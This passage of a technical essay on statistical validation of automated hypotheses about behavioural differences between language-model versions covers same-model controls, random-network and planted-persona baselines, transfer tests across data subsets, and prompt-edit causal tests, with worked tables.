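To check the whole procedure, the company can collect two batches of answers from the old version, label them as two different models, and run every step from the proposer to the correction for multiple tests. Both batches come from the same model, so any hypothesis the procedure accepts is false. If the procedure works and the target false discovery rate is 5%, the chance that it accepts any hypothesis is at most 5%, so even one accepted hypothesis is a good reason to look for a fault.

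This control can reveal that someone tested hypotheses on the discovery data, stopped collecting scores when the results looked favourable, or let the judge see the batch labels. It can also show that the model's provider changed something between the two batches. But it cannot reveal a judge's bias towards long answers, because two batches from one model have the same typical length.

An altered copy of the old version's answers can show whether length affects the judge's verdicts. The company adds neutral sentences to one batch until the answers are as long as the new version's, without adding any warnings, and has the judge compare them with the unaltered answers. The true AUC for "adds warnings more often" is 0.5, so a measured AUC of 0.58 would mean that length alone accounts for about 0.08. If the comparison between the old and new versions gave 0.60, little evidence would remain for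 the hypothesis. The same method works for headings, bullet points and a more formal tone.

Pope and colleagues did not compare a model with itself. The closest they came was testing the Harry Potter model on prompts about personality and values, where no hypothesis passed. This is reassuring about the statistical part of their procedure, but it is weaker evidence than a same-model control, because the two models do differ and nobody knows how large a difference the test should have found on those prompts.

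### Networks that have learned nothing

Researchers who study internal features can use a stricter control by describing the features of a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so its features cannot be evidence of learned concepts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of the same models with randomised weights. A Llama model described each feature, then used the description to predict whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature.

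The descriptions of features from trained and random networks had similar AUCs in the largest model, but the gap was wider in the smallest models. In a separate control, the researchers fed the trained model random noise in place of each word, so that a word had no consistent meaning across occurrences. The AUC in this control was close to 0.5, so the scoring method does not give high scores to everything.

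The descriptions from random networks were therefore correct, in that they predicted when a feature would be active. Many of these features responded to one or a few words, and a random network can preserve that much information about its input. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests that they represented more abstract concepts. A measure of how widely each feature's activity was spread across words captured this difference, but the average description score did not.

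*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In the best-performing control, features could move only slightly from their random starting directions. Descriptions of these features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. The scores were also close for finding features that match a given concept (0.69 against 0.72) and for using features to edit facts in the model's answers (0.73 against 0.72).

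The result is less extreme than these figures suggest, because the control still had some freedom to learn. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the score for editing facts fell to about 0.6. When they instead fixed which texts activate each feature, only about 30% of the features had descriptions that scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the controls succeed partly because there are tens of thousands of features, so some will match a concept by chance. The best of many worthless hypotheses gets a good score on its discovery data for the same reason.

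Both studies show that a score is hard to interpret without knowing what score the same method gives when the claim being tested is false. This also applies to hypotheses about behaviour. Suppose a company retrains a model on safety examples and finds that it has become more formal. To check whether the safety examples caused the change, the company could retrain another copy of the original model on unrelated text for just as long. If the hypothesis that the model became more formal also passes for that copy, the change probably comes from retraining in general.

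### Planted behaviours

All the controls so far test for false findings. To measure what a procedure misses, researchers have to plant a behaviour and see whether the procedure finds it. Pope and colleagues did this with 36 personas, including religious beliefs, political views and a desire for wealth. They compared Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a copy instructed to answer like someone with one of these traits. For each persona, they used 35 groups of prompts, each written to test for one of the other traits, and generated one hypothesis per group. They repeated the experiment four times.

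On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed the held-out test, and in every run at least one of them named the planted trait. With so many hypotheses, that standard is easy to meet. If the judge that matched hypotheses to traits wrongly accepted 5% of the hypotheses, it would find at least one match in 83% of runs even if none of them named the trait. A better measure is the share of prompt groups that led to a matching hypothesis, which averaged 65%.

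The share of prompt groups that exposed a persona was 88% for wanting to influence the world but only 10% for opposing LGBTQ rights. A company that used only ten prompt groups would have about a 35% chance of missing the second trait entirely. Pope and colleagues think the model hardly expressed this persona, probably because it was reluctant to. Gun rights support (46%) and atheism (48%) were hard to find because they showed up only when a prompt touched on a related subject. Yet the prompts about LGBTQ rights were among the best at exposing other personas, revealing 87% of them. It is hard to predict which prompts will expose an unknown behaviour, so using a wide range is safer.

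These personas were also much easier to detect than the side effects of the three modified models, whose confirmed hypotheses had average AUCs of about 0.58 to 0.74. A company can plant a weaker behaviour by giving the instruction on only some of the prompts. If it does so on a random fifth, the personas' average AUC falls from 0.94 to about 0.59, similar to the faint effects in the Harry Potter model. Repeating this at several strengths shows how small a change the procedure can reliably find. Models trained to have a hidden behaviour, like those in *AuditBench*, are a more realistic but more expensive test.

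When the procedure misses a planted behaviour, the company can write the correct hypothesis itself and give it to the judge. If the hypothesis passes, the proposer failed to generate it. If it fails, either the prompts did not bring out the behaviour or the judge failed to detect it, and reading a few responses will usually show which.

Some cases with known answers occur naturally. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, used test questions that already had labels, such as the school standard for each maths problem. They counted the questions under a label as a known failure group if the model got at least a third of them wrong. GPT-4o had one such group among 49 maths standards, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had five. The researchers then gave the questions to four kinds of proposer and had a judge rate, from 1 to 5, how closely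 the best proposed description matched each known group.

Direct prompting, in which GPT-4o read all the questions that the model got wrong, received average scores between 2.9 and 4.5 across seven combinations of model and dataset. A method that first clustered the questions never averaged above 3.25. According to the researchers, a score of 4 usually means the description is detailed enough to use, while a score of 3 often means it leaves out something important. Showing the proposer the model's reasoning as well as the questions sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. For health questions, adding the reasoning lowered the score for direct prompting from 3.5 to 2.2.

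The judge's ratings for direct prompting agreed well with a person's, with kappas of 0.74 and 0.84 under two ways of penalising larger disagreements more. But the scores measure only what a proposer misses. False descriptions do not lower them, so a proposer that listed every topic in school mathematics would score well. Stringham and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to assess the full list of descriptions. Their results complement the false discovery rates that Madras and colleagues measured, and a company needs both kinds of figure to judge a proposer.

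Planted answers can also reveal that a reassuring measure is misleading. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, and trained four designs of autoencoder on them. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common, and the best recovered 43%. With real activations, the true features are unknown, so researchers could have measured the variation explained but not the share of features recovered.

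### Hypotheses that pass but miss the planted trait

The persona experiment also shows that passing the test is weak evidence that a description is the right one. Pope and colleagues found that hypotheses naming the planted trait had an average AUC of 0.96 on held-out prompts from the same group. Hypotheses that missed the trait still averaged 0.90, far above the threshold for passing.

One of their examples suggests why. The planted persona was a Hindu, and the prompt asked whether the model would say that attraction to the same gender is natural. The unmodified model answered as an AI without personal opinions and referred to scientific understanding. The copy with the persona spoke of the Vedas and of dharma, or righteous conduct. A hypothesis that one model answers as a neutral AI and the other from personal conviction would separate such responses very well. It would be true, but it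 would fit a Christian or Muslim persona equally well, so a reader would not learn what the developers had changed.

Pope and colleagues found that the hypotheses that missed the trait typically described something related but less specific. The test cannot rule these out, because it measures only whether a statement helps the judge tell the models apart, not whether another statement would fit better. The AUC does not reliably distinguish them from the hypotheses that identified the trait, because the two groups' scores overlap.

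To decide between two descriptions, the company needs responses for which the descriptions predict different scores. If the candidates are "adds warnings more often" and "writes more cautiously", it can compare the versions on answers that contain no warnings. If the new version still uses more cautious phrases there, such as "it may be" and "in some cases", the warnings hypothesis explains at most part of the difference.

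## Testing transfer to other subsets of the data

Held-out data normally come from the same source as the discovery data, so any peculiarity of that source affects both. Suppose the company took its 200 health prompts from a forum where 80% of the questions are about drug doses. The old version includes a warning in 30% of its answers, whatever the health question. The new version includes one in 85% of its answers to dose questions and 30% of its answers to other health questions. With an error-free yes-or-no judge, the AUC on held-out forum prompts will be about 0.72, and the hypothesis that the new version adds warnings more often will pass easily. On health questions from a source where only 10% are about doses, the AUC would be about 0.53.

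A template can have the same effect. If every prompt ends with "explain this to a patient", the new version may be reacting to that phrase, which every held-out prompt also contains. Or one user may have written most of the prompts and habitually asked for "all the risks". Keeping related prompts on one side of the split does not help when the whole dataset is effectively one family, and more data from the same source only gives a more precise estimate of the same peculiarity. Corrections for multiple testing don't help either. The guarantee that Madras and colleagues prove covers the kinds of query their method samples, and leaves open whether a finding transfers to other prompt set-ups.

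The company therefore has to test the hypothesis on subsets other than the one the proposer used to write it. The hypothesis transfers if it still predicts how the versions differ on those subsets.

### One neuron with three meanings

In a well-known study, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) read the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Each neuron is one number in the model's activations. For neuron 221, the top sentences followed a different pattern in each dataset. In 164,246 questions from the website Quora, they were questions about the meaning of songs. In 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described an event. In 198,085 sentences from novels, they were about characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of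 a briefcase or pocket.

Someone who read only the Quora sentences would have concluded that the neuron detects questions about songs, and testing on a held-out half of the Quora data would probably have confirmed this conclusion.

The researchers then checked how common this was. They took the top ten sentences for randomly chosen neurons and for random combinations of neurons, and added sets of ten random sentences. Two people looked for a pattern in each set without knowing which kind it was. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random combinations and 14% of the random sets. But the patterns changed with the dataset, and a neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

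Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the datasets, each of which covers a narrow range of possible sentences. A simple classifier could tell from BERT's activations which dataset a sentence came from. BERT also gives similar activations to sentences with similar meanings, so when one sentence is at the top of a list, similar sentences tend to be there too, and the list looks like a concept. Readers may also have imagined some of the patterns, since one person found 23 patterns in 40 lists and another found 40 in 25 lists.

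Some of BERT's patterns did hold across all four datasets. The researchers also checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within any one dataset, about a quarter of word-neuron pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.6% showed the same trend in all four, though that is still far more than chance would produce.

Newer methods have the same difficulty. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Google's Gemma 2 models that respond to whether a question is answerable. Features that worked on one dataset of such questions transferred inconsistently to others, as did probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations. A proposer that reads 20 response pairs from one forum has much the same problem as the people who read the Quora sentences.

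### The procedure

A transfer test reuses the held-out test with few changes:

1. Define the subsets before anyone sees how the hypotheses score on them.
2. Test each frozen hypothesis on each subset, with the same wording, direction, judge and settings.
3. Report the result for every subset in a table.
4. Correct for the additional tests.

The order matters because there are many ways to divide a set of prompts. If the company sees a poor result on travel prompts, it could keep splitting them, first into adventure travel and city breaks, then into short and long questions, until some group passes by chance. It should also define subsets by properties of the prompts, not the responses, since selecting on responses can make identical models appear to differ.

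Keeping a hypothesis's wording fixed across subsets can be hard. "Adds warnings" fits health answers well, but on coding prompts a tester may want to change it to "adds notes about errors", which is a new hypothesis and needs its own test. Some hypotheses also include a condition that limits where they apply, such as "adds warnings to answers about medicines". It makes no sense to test this one on travel prompts, but when the company freezes its wording, it can add a second version without the condition and test that.

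The company should calculate the AUC separately within each subset. If it pools the scores, it will compare new coding answers with old health answers, and the old health answers may well score higher simply because health answers contain more warnings.

Transfer tests can often use more data than the original test. The proposer wrote the health hypotheses from health prompts alone, so all 200 law prompts can be used to test them, including the 100 that served as discovery data for the law hypotheses. This holds only if the proposer received no information from the other subsets. Pope and colleagues, for example, can give their proposer a summary of themes from hypotheses that have already passed, so that it looks for something different. This option passes a little information between subsets.

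The size of the correction depends on how many hypotheses the company tests. It accepted four hypotheses on held-out data. Testing each of them on five other subsets makes 20 tests, so a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.0025. Testing all 60 hypotheses would make 300 tests and require a p-value below about 0.00017. Testing only the accepted hypotheses is usually better.

The company doesn't need to correct for the number of subsets if it wants to claim only that a hypothesis holds on every subset, and requires a p-value below 0.05 on each. If the claim is false, the hypothesis is false on at least one subset, and its chance of passing there is at most 5%. But this standard is strict, because a true hypothesis tested with 80% power on each of five subsets would pass all five only about a third of the time.

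### Which subsets to compare

Different splits reveal different peculiarities:

| Split by | Example | Peculiarity it can reveal | What usually stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Health, then travel | An unusual mix of subjects | Template and source |
| Source | A forum, then the company's own chat logs | A template, or one group's style | Language |
| Language | English, then French | A reaction to particular words | Subject matter |
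| Time | January, then June | A passing event in the news | Product and typical users |
| Model version | This release, then the next one | A quirk of one training run | Prompts |

Topic is the easiest split because most datasets already have topic labels, but it is also the easiest to overrate, since prompts on 20 topics may all come from one template. When a template is the main worry, the company can write new prompts by hand. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) did this for a temporary failure during training, in which small Pythia models choose the wrong one of two names to complete a sentence. The main experiments used rigid sentence templates, and the paper repeated the test on 34 hand-written sentences with varied grammar. At their worst points, the three models chose correctly on only one, five and five of these sentences, whereas guessing would have given about 17. A small set of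 new prompts can therefore be informative when the effect is large, although these sentences kept the same arrangement of names and are not ordinary text.

Transfer between sources may work in only one direction. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained probes to predict how much of an answer a model still has to write, and compared them with always guessing the typical length. Probes trained on natural-language datasets beat that baseline in 29 of 44 combinations of model and new dataset, while those trained on artificial tasks beat it in only two of 28, both times on another counting task. A hypothesis from a narrow set of artificial prompts is probably also less likely to transfer than one from varied conversations. Hypotheses from a test suite may therefore fail in the company's chat logs even if a hypothesis from the logs holds on the test suite.

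To test transfer across languages, the company can translate its held-out prompts, which keeps the questions the same. But the judge may be worse at recognising a warning in French or Thai, so someone who speaks the language should check a sample of its scores before the company attributes a low AUC to the model's behaviour.

In a time split, the proposer reads prompts from before a chosen date, and the test uses later ones. This split most closely matches how people use many findings, because the company usually wants to know how the new version will respond to next month's prompts. The company should send the later prompts to the same two versions, or it will confuse changes in what users ask with changes in the models.

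Whether to test a hypothesis on other model versions depends on what it claims. The hypothesis that a new version adds more warnings than the old one can be true even if the next release stops doing so, but a claim that a training method makes models more cautious needs to be tested on several models. Findings from a search on one model can be very specific to that model and the task used. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) searched for irrelevant prompts that steer OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on a particular benchmark. The prompts generally had little effect on other models or benchmarks. The main exception was transfer between GSM8K and MATH500, which are both sets of maths problems.

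That exception is also a reason to include at least one subset that is quite unlike the source. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's reasoning would end in a correct answer, and the probe transferred well in both directions between GSM8K and OlympiadBench. These differ in difficulty, but both consist of maths problems, so the result gives little reason to expect transfer to legal questions. In the running example, law is similar to health, because people ask for advice on both and a bad answer could hurt them. Coding and creative writing differ more from health.

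### The warnings hypothesis on six topics

Suppose the company tests the warnings hypothesis with 100 judgments per subset, so that each AUC has a standard error of about 0.058:

| Subset | AUC | Rough 95% range | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health (source) | 0.72 | 0.61–0.83 | 0.0001 |
| Law | 0.70 | 0.59–0.81 | 0.0003 |
| Travel | 0.55 | 0.44–0.66 | 0.19 |
| History | 0.52 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.37 |
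| Coding | 0.50 | 0.39–0.61 | 0.50 |
| Creative writing | 0.48 | 0.37–0.59 | 0.63 |

The hypothesis transfers to law, where the AUC is almost as high as on health and the p-value is well below 0.0025. It does not pass on any other subset.

The average AUC over the five new subsets is 0.55, with a p-value of about 0.03 given 500 judgments in total. The table suggests that the new version adds many more warnings on legal questions and few or none elsewhere, since the other four subsets average 0.51. This pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, because if the true AUC were 0.55 on all five subsets, at least one would reach 0.70 only about 2% of the time. A company that reported only the average would conclude that the new version adds slightly more warnings everywhere.

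The travel result is inconclusive, because an uncorrected test of this size would detect a small effect (a true AUC of 0.55) only about 22% of the time. The coding result does not prove that there is no effect either. The company would need the same result from about 360 judgments to rule out an AUC above 0.55 on coding prompts.

Two subsets also don't necessarily differ just because one passed and the other failed. At the 0.05 level with 100 judgments, an AUC of 0.60 passes and one of 0.59 fails. The company has to compare the subsets directly. The difference between two of these AUCs has a standard error of about 0.08, so the gap of 0.17 between health and travel is about two standard errors. That is some evidence of a difference, but the health AUC of 0.72 is probably a little too high, because the company picked this hypothesis for doing well on health prompts.

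Averages also hide differences between subsets in real data. *FailureScope* (2026) used the failures of other models to predict which tasks a language model would fail, leaving out each of 17 models in turn. The mean AUC was 0.84, but the AUC was 1.00 for GPT-4o mini and 0.51 for Yi-34B. Predictions were accurate for models with many benchmark results and less reliable for older models with few.

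Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gives a transfer table for a trained probe. The probe predicts from a model's activations, just before it starts to answer, whether the answer will be correct. Kazei trained it on one of three question sets and tested it on the other two without retraining, which makes six transfers for each model. The margin is the number of percentage points by which the probe's accuracy exceeds that of always guessing the more common outcome:

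| Model | Margin on the same dataset | Margin on other datasets | Transfers that beat guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +18.9 | +15.2 | 5 of 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +13.1 | −7.0 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +8.7 | −1.2 | 3 of 6 |

The probe for Llama keeps 81% of its margin. Gemma's average is −7.0 because two of its six transfers, both to a set of factual questions called PopQA, fell more than 30 points below guessing. The other four beat guessing by 8.3 points on average. The probe's cut-off may explain part of the drop on PopQA, since a probe that ranks answers well will still have low accuracy if it labels too many of them as correct. AUC does not depend on the cut-off, so it is a better measure for comparing subsets.

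### How far confirmed hypotheses transferred

Pope and colleagues report transfer for every set of prompts they used. Each set consists of groups on related subjects: 135 about personality and values, 50 from BOLD and 15 from TruthfulQA. They tested each accepted hypothesis on held-out prompts from its own group and on prompts from other groups in the same set. The last column below is the share of the margin over 0.5 that remains on the other groups:

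| Modified model | Prompts | Accepted | AUC, own group | AUC, other groups | Margin kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained on another model's reasoning | Personality | 108 of 135 | 0.740 | 0.686 | 78% |
| | BOLD | 25.3 of 50 | 0.703 | 0.636 | 67% |
| | TruthfulQA | 12.7 of 15 | 0.707 | 0.661 | 78% |
| Ten facts overwritten | Personality | 41 of 135 | 0.626 | 0.571 | 56% |
| | BOLD | 37.3 of 50 | 0.709 | 0.608 | 52% |
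| | TruthfulQA | 12.7 of 15 | 0.705 | 0.681 | 88% |
| Made to forget Harry Potter | Personality | 0 of 135 | – | – | – |
| | BOLD | 10 of 50 | 0.588 | 0.551 | 58% |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.7 of 15 | 0.578 | 0.536 | 46% |

Pope and colleagues describe the AUCs on other groups as only moderately lower, and conclude that many hypotheses generalise. That is fair for the retrained model, which now reasons step by step on almost any subject. But for the model with overwritten facts, nearly half of the margin disappears on two of the three sets.

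Individual hypotheses vary much more than these averages. One hypothesis from prompts about immigration was that the original model gives hostile answers full of anecdotes, while the retrained one gives a neutral analysis of policy. Its AUC fell from 0.875 to 0.679 on other groups. Another, from prompts about LGBTQ rights, was that the original model sometimes repeats derogatory arguments and the retrained one avoids them. Its AUC fell from 0.731 to 0.555. For the hypothesis that the model with overwritten facts describes entertainers as political figures, the AUC fell from 0.877 to 0.555, which is unsurprising because most other BOLD prompts are not about entertainers.

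One hypothesis, generated from prompts about whether humans should monitor AI, had a higher AUC on prompts about other subjects (0.846) than on the original ones (0.730). According to the hypothesis, the original model contradicts itself and digresses into anecdotes, while the retrained model stays focused on the safety trade-offs of monitoring. The part about digressing probably fits other subjects even better than monitoring, so the high AUC supports that part but gives no reason to think that the part about monitoring holds elsewhere.

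These figures all measure transfer between topics, not between sources. Every prompt about personality and values asks whether a given statement is something the model would say, and every BOLD prompt asks it to finish a sentence. A difference that appears only when a model assesses a statement could transfer to all 135 personality groups and still be absent from ordinary conversation.

### How much of the gap comes from selection

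Part of this gap may be the winner's curse. Hypotheses had to pass only on their own groups to appear in Pope and colleagues' table, and this selection alone would produce a gap even if every difference were equally strong on all groups.

Pope and colleagues do not discuss this, but they also give averages over all hypotheses, including those that failed. Averaged over the three sets of prompts, the AUC for the retrained model falls from 0.675 on a hypothesis's own group to 0.648 on the others. This gap of 0.027 is about half the gap of 0.056 for accepted hypotheses alone. Removing the selection also roughly halves the gap for the model with overwritten facts, from 0.060 to 0.033.

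This comparison overstates the importance of selection. A hypothesis that is false everywhere has an AUC of about 0.5 on every group, so including many such hypotheses shrinks the average gap for a reason unrelated to luck. They should not change the share of the margin that remains, because they add nothing to the margin on any group. Yet including the failed hypotheses raises that share from 74% to 85% for the retrained model and from 67% to 74% for the one with overwritten facts. Selection therefore probably explains some of the gap, but less than half. Small differences between the two sets of averages mean little, because the averages come from partly different runs.

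Selection should matter most for faint effects, because few hypotheses pass and those that do usually pass partly by luck. If the measured AUCs roughly follow a normal distribution, the contribution of luck to each gap can be estimated from the pass rates and cut-offs. On personality prompts, luck would account for about 0.01 of the 0.054 gap for the retrained model and about 0.03 of the 0.055 gap for the model with overwritten facts. For the Harry Potter model on BOLD, it would account for about 0.03 of the 0.037 gap. The Harry Potter model's hypotheses may therefore hold about as well on other BOLD groups as on their own.

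The experiment with planted personas is evidence that much of the gap can be real. Selection hardly mattered there, because nearly every hypothesis passed, yet the average AUC was 0.06 lower on other groups. It fell by 0.04 for hypotheses that named the planted trait and by 0.08 for those that missed it. So when two descriptions do equally well on the source subset, the one that transfers better may be closer to what the developers changed.

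A company can remove the effect of selection by scoring its accepted hypotheses on new prompts from the source subset. It should then compare the scores on other subsets with these new scores, not with the scores on which it accepted the hypotheses.

### When a hypothesis fails to transfer

**A true hypothesis may hold on only some of the data.** The Harry Potter model showed almost no detectable difference from the original except on BOLD, where it left blanks, gave generic answers and made more factual errors. None of the accepted hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter, so these differences were unintended side effects. A company that accepted only differences found on all three sets of prompts would have missed them.

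A local effect is much more useful to know about when it is limited to a meaningful category, such as health questions, than when it is limited to questions from this forum. To find out which limit applies, the company can change one property at a time. If the warnings hypothesis holds on health questions from a different source, the topic probably matters. If it fails there but holds on travel questions from the same forum, the cause is more likely to be the forum's template or its users.

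A hypothesis may also fail on a subset because the prompts gave the behaviour no opportunity to appear. Suppose neither version puts a warning in more than 2% of its coding answers, because most of the prompts ask for harmless things like sorting a list. The AUC will be close to 0.5 whatever the new version has learned about warnings. The company should therefore report how often each version shows the behaviour on each subset, as well as the AUC. It can then test the hypothesis on coding prompts for which a warning would be natural, such as requests to delete files or store passwords. If the new version adds no more warnings than the old one there either, that is evidence that the difference between them does not extend to coding.

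The test may also have too little data, as with the travel prompts, or the judge may work badly on the new subset. A judge that recognises medical warnings may not count "back up your database first" as a warning. Researchers can check for this by giving the judge a few answers from each subset that are known to contain warnings.

### When a hypothesis transfers

If a hypothesis also holds on other subsets, the original result is less likely to come from a peculiarity of the source subset, unless the other subsets share that peculiarity. The subsets nearly always share a judge, and a judge that rates longer answers as more cautious will do so on every topic. Such an error can transfer better than a real effect, because real behaviour usually depends on what the user asked. An AUC of 0.65 on all six subsets, including creative writing, would therefore be a reason to check the judge. In the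 running example, the AUCs near 0.5 on coding and creative writing are mildly reassuring. If the new version's answers are also longer on those two subsets, length alone is unlikely to explain the results on health and law.

Transfer also does not establish a cause. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small models to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. One checks that there are as many opening as closing brackets, and the other checks that the brackets nest properly. All the models scored at least 99% on held-out strings of the same kind, so the researchers could not tell from that test which rule a model had learned. They then tested the models on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. Some models followed the counting rule, others followed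 the nesting rule, and a few judged by the first bracket alone.

The researchers could partly predict this from the models' attention, which determines how strongly a model draws on each part of its input. Models whose attention followed the nesting of the familiar strings were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the new ones. But models with one common type of this attention pattern applied the rule better when the researchers made their attention uniform across the input. The pattern therefore helped predict which models would apply the rule to new data, even though it seemed to interfere with their doing so. The models were tiny and the task was artificial, but the result shows that a feature can predict a behaviour without producing it.

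The same could be true of the topic in the warnings hypothesis. If a worried tone triggers the warnings, and questions about health and law share that tone, the hypothesis will transfer from one topic to the other even though neither topic causes the warnings. Sorting existing prompts by topic cannot separate the two explanations if prompts on those topics nearly always have a worried tone.

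## Editing the prompt to test a claimed cause

If a serious topic and a worried tone nearly always occur together, tests on existing prompts cannot show which of them triggers the warnings, however many subsets they cover. Editing the prompts can. The company rewrites each health prompt in a calm tone without changing what it asks, then collects new answers from both versions to both wordings. Suppose an error-free yes-or-no judge finds warnings at these rates:

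| Health prompts | Old version | New version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried wording | 30% | 74% | 44 points |
| Calm wording | 26% | 32% | 6 points |

The topic is the same in both rows, so it can't explain the 44-point gap by itself. Most of the gap depends on the worried tone. The company has to run the edit on both versions to learn this, because an equal drop in both rates would have shown that tone is a cause of warnings but not of the difference between the versions.

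### Predicting answers to edited prompts

A good explanation of a model's behaviour should let a reader predict how the model will respond to an edited input. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this property counterfactual simulatability. In the paper's example, a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that it also answers yes to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader.

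Precision is the share of related questions on which a reader's inference from the model's explanation matches the model's answer, counting only questions for which the explanation implies an answer. Generality is how varied those questions are. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explained their own answers with a precision of about 80% on tasks with two possible answers, where guessing would give 50%. Precision did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations. For example, GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich might be hard to find in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork, but then said that pork belly was not hard to find there.

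A reader may be able to predict the answers without any explanation, so *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compares predictions made with and without one. Readers can also disagree about what an explanation implies. Chen and colleagues' human readers agreed only moderately on one task (kappa 0.50) and weakly on the other (0.27). A claim that names one edit and the size of the expected change is less open to interpretation.

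### How CHIVE looks for causes

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues published CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which produces such claims automatically. It has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat.
2. **Screen.** An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour, which stays fixed from then on.
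3. **Investigate.** An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses, and has a separate judge answer the fixed question for every response.
4. **Verify.** Another judge scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

An investigation costs about $1 to $2. In one of them, Gemma 3 27B had to explain an animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. The call randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters to a and b and left everything else alone, the error appeared in 1 of 30. The agent also tried other edits:

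| Edit | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename to a and b | 3% |
| Rename to multiplier and offset | 10% |
| Rename to range and offset | 20% |
| Rename to upper and lower | 57% |
| Rename only max | 17% |
| Rename only min | 7% |
| Add a comment explaining the parameters | 73% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs | 43% |

The table supports the agent's conclusions that Gemma relies on the names instead of the arithmetic and that the surrounding code plays no role. But the agent also said it had refuted the idea that Gemma avoids pointing out a bug in order to stay helpful, even though asking Gemma to point out bugs halved the error rate.

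Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured results of the experiments as correct answers, not such explanations, which may be partly wrong or leave out important causes.

The target model's own explanation is not a substitute for editing the prompt. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning attributed this to the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, Qwen3-8B chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

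### Which claims count as true

Each investigation yields up to four claims of the form "this edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points". Karvonen and colleagues count a claim as true if the measured rate moved by at least 50 points and false if it moved by at most 15, and they drop claims that fall in between.

Dropping intermediate effects makes the labels more reliable. If an edit's true effect is a 30-point change in the rate, a measurement based on 30 responses will fall on either side of a 30-point cutoff about equally often, so the label would be nearly random. The gap also makes chance less likely to produce a wrong label. For a behaviour that occurs half the time, an edit with no effect will appear to move the rate by 30 points or more in about 3% of experiments, but by 50 or more in only about 1 in 7,000.

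Excluding close calls also makes the test easier, so a predictor's score on these claims will overstate how well it would do on an arbitrary edit. The test then leaves out moderate causes. In the Gemma case, asking for bugs moved the rate by 44 points and the names "upper" and "lower" moved it by 30, so neither edit could become a claim. An edit labelled "false" can still have a real effect of up to about 15 points. And if a behaviour occurs 40% of the time, removing its cause entirely cannot produce a true claim, because the rate can fall by at most 40 points.

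Three filters remove other unsuitable claims. In the first, a judge flags confounded edits, meaning those that change more than one thing, which removes about 10% of claims. The other two filters deal with unstable behaviour, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after any small change to the prompt. In one, a judge keeps only claims whose proposed mechanism it considers concrete. In the other, a new agent receives a description of the edit, such as "change the athlete to a musician", and makes the edit again in its own way. About 90% of the claims pass this last filter.

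For Gemma, filtering the claims and balancing the numbers of true and false ones reduced the set from 4,433 to 1,294, with most claims removed at the concreteness step. The final set therefore over-represents behaviours with clear-cut causes, although the researchers' main results also held on the unfiltered claims.

### Whether reading activations helps

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test three tools that read a model's activations. An activation oracle answers questions about them, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder lists the active features with a description of each. A predictor model read the transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also call one of the tools up to five times. The table gives each predictor's AUC for telling true claims from false ones:

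| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

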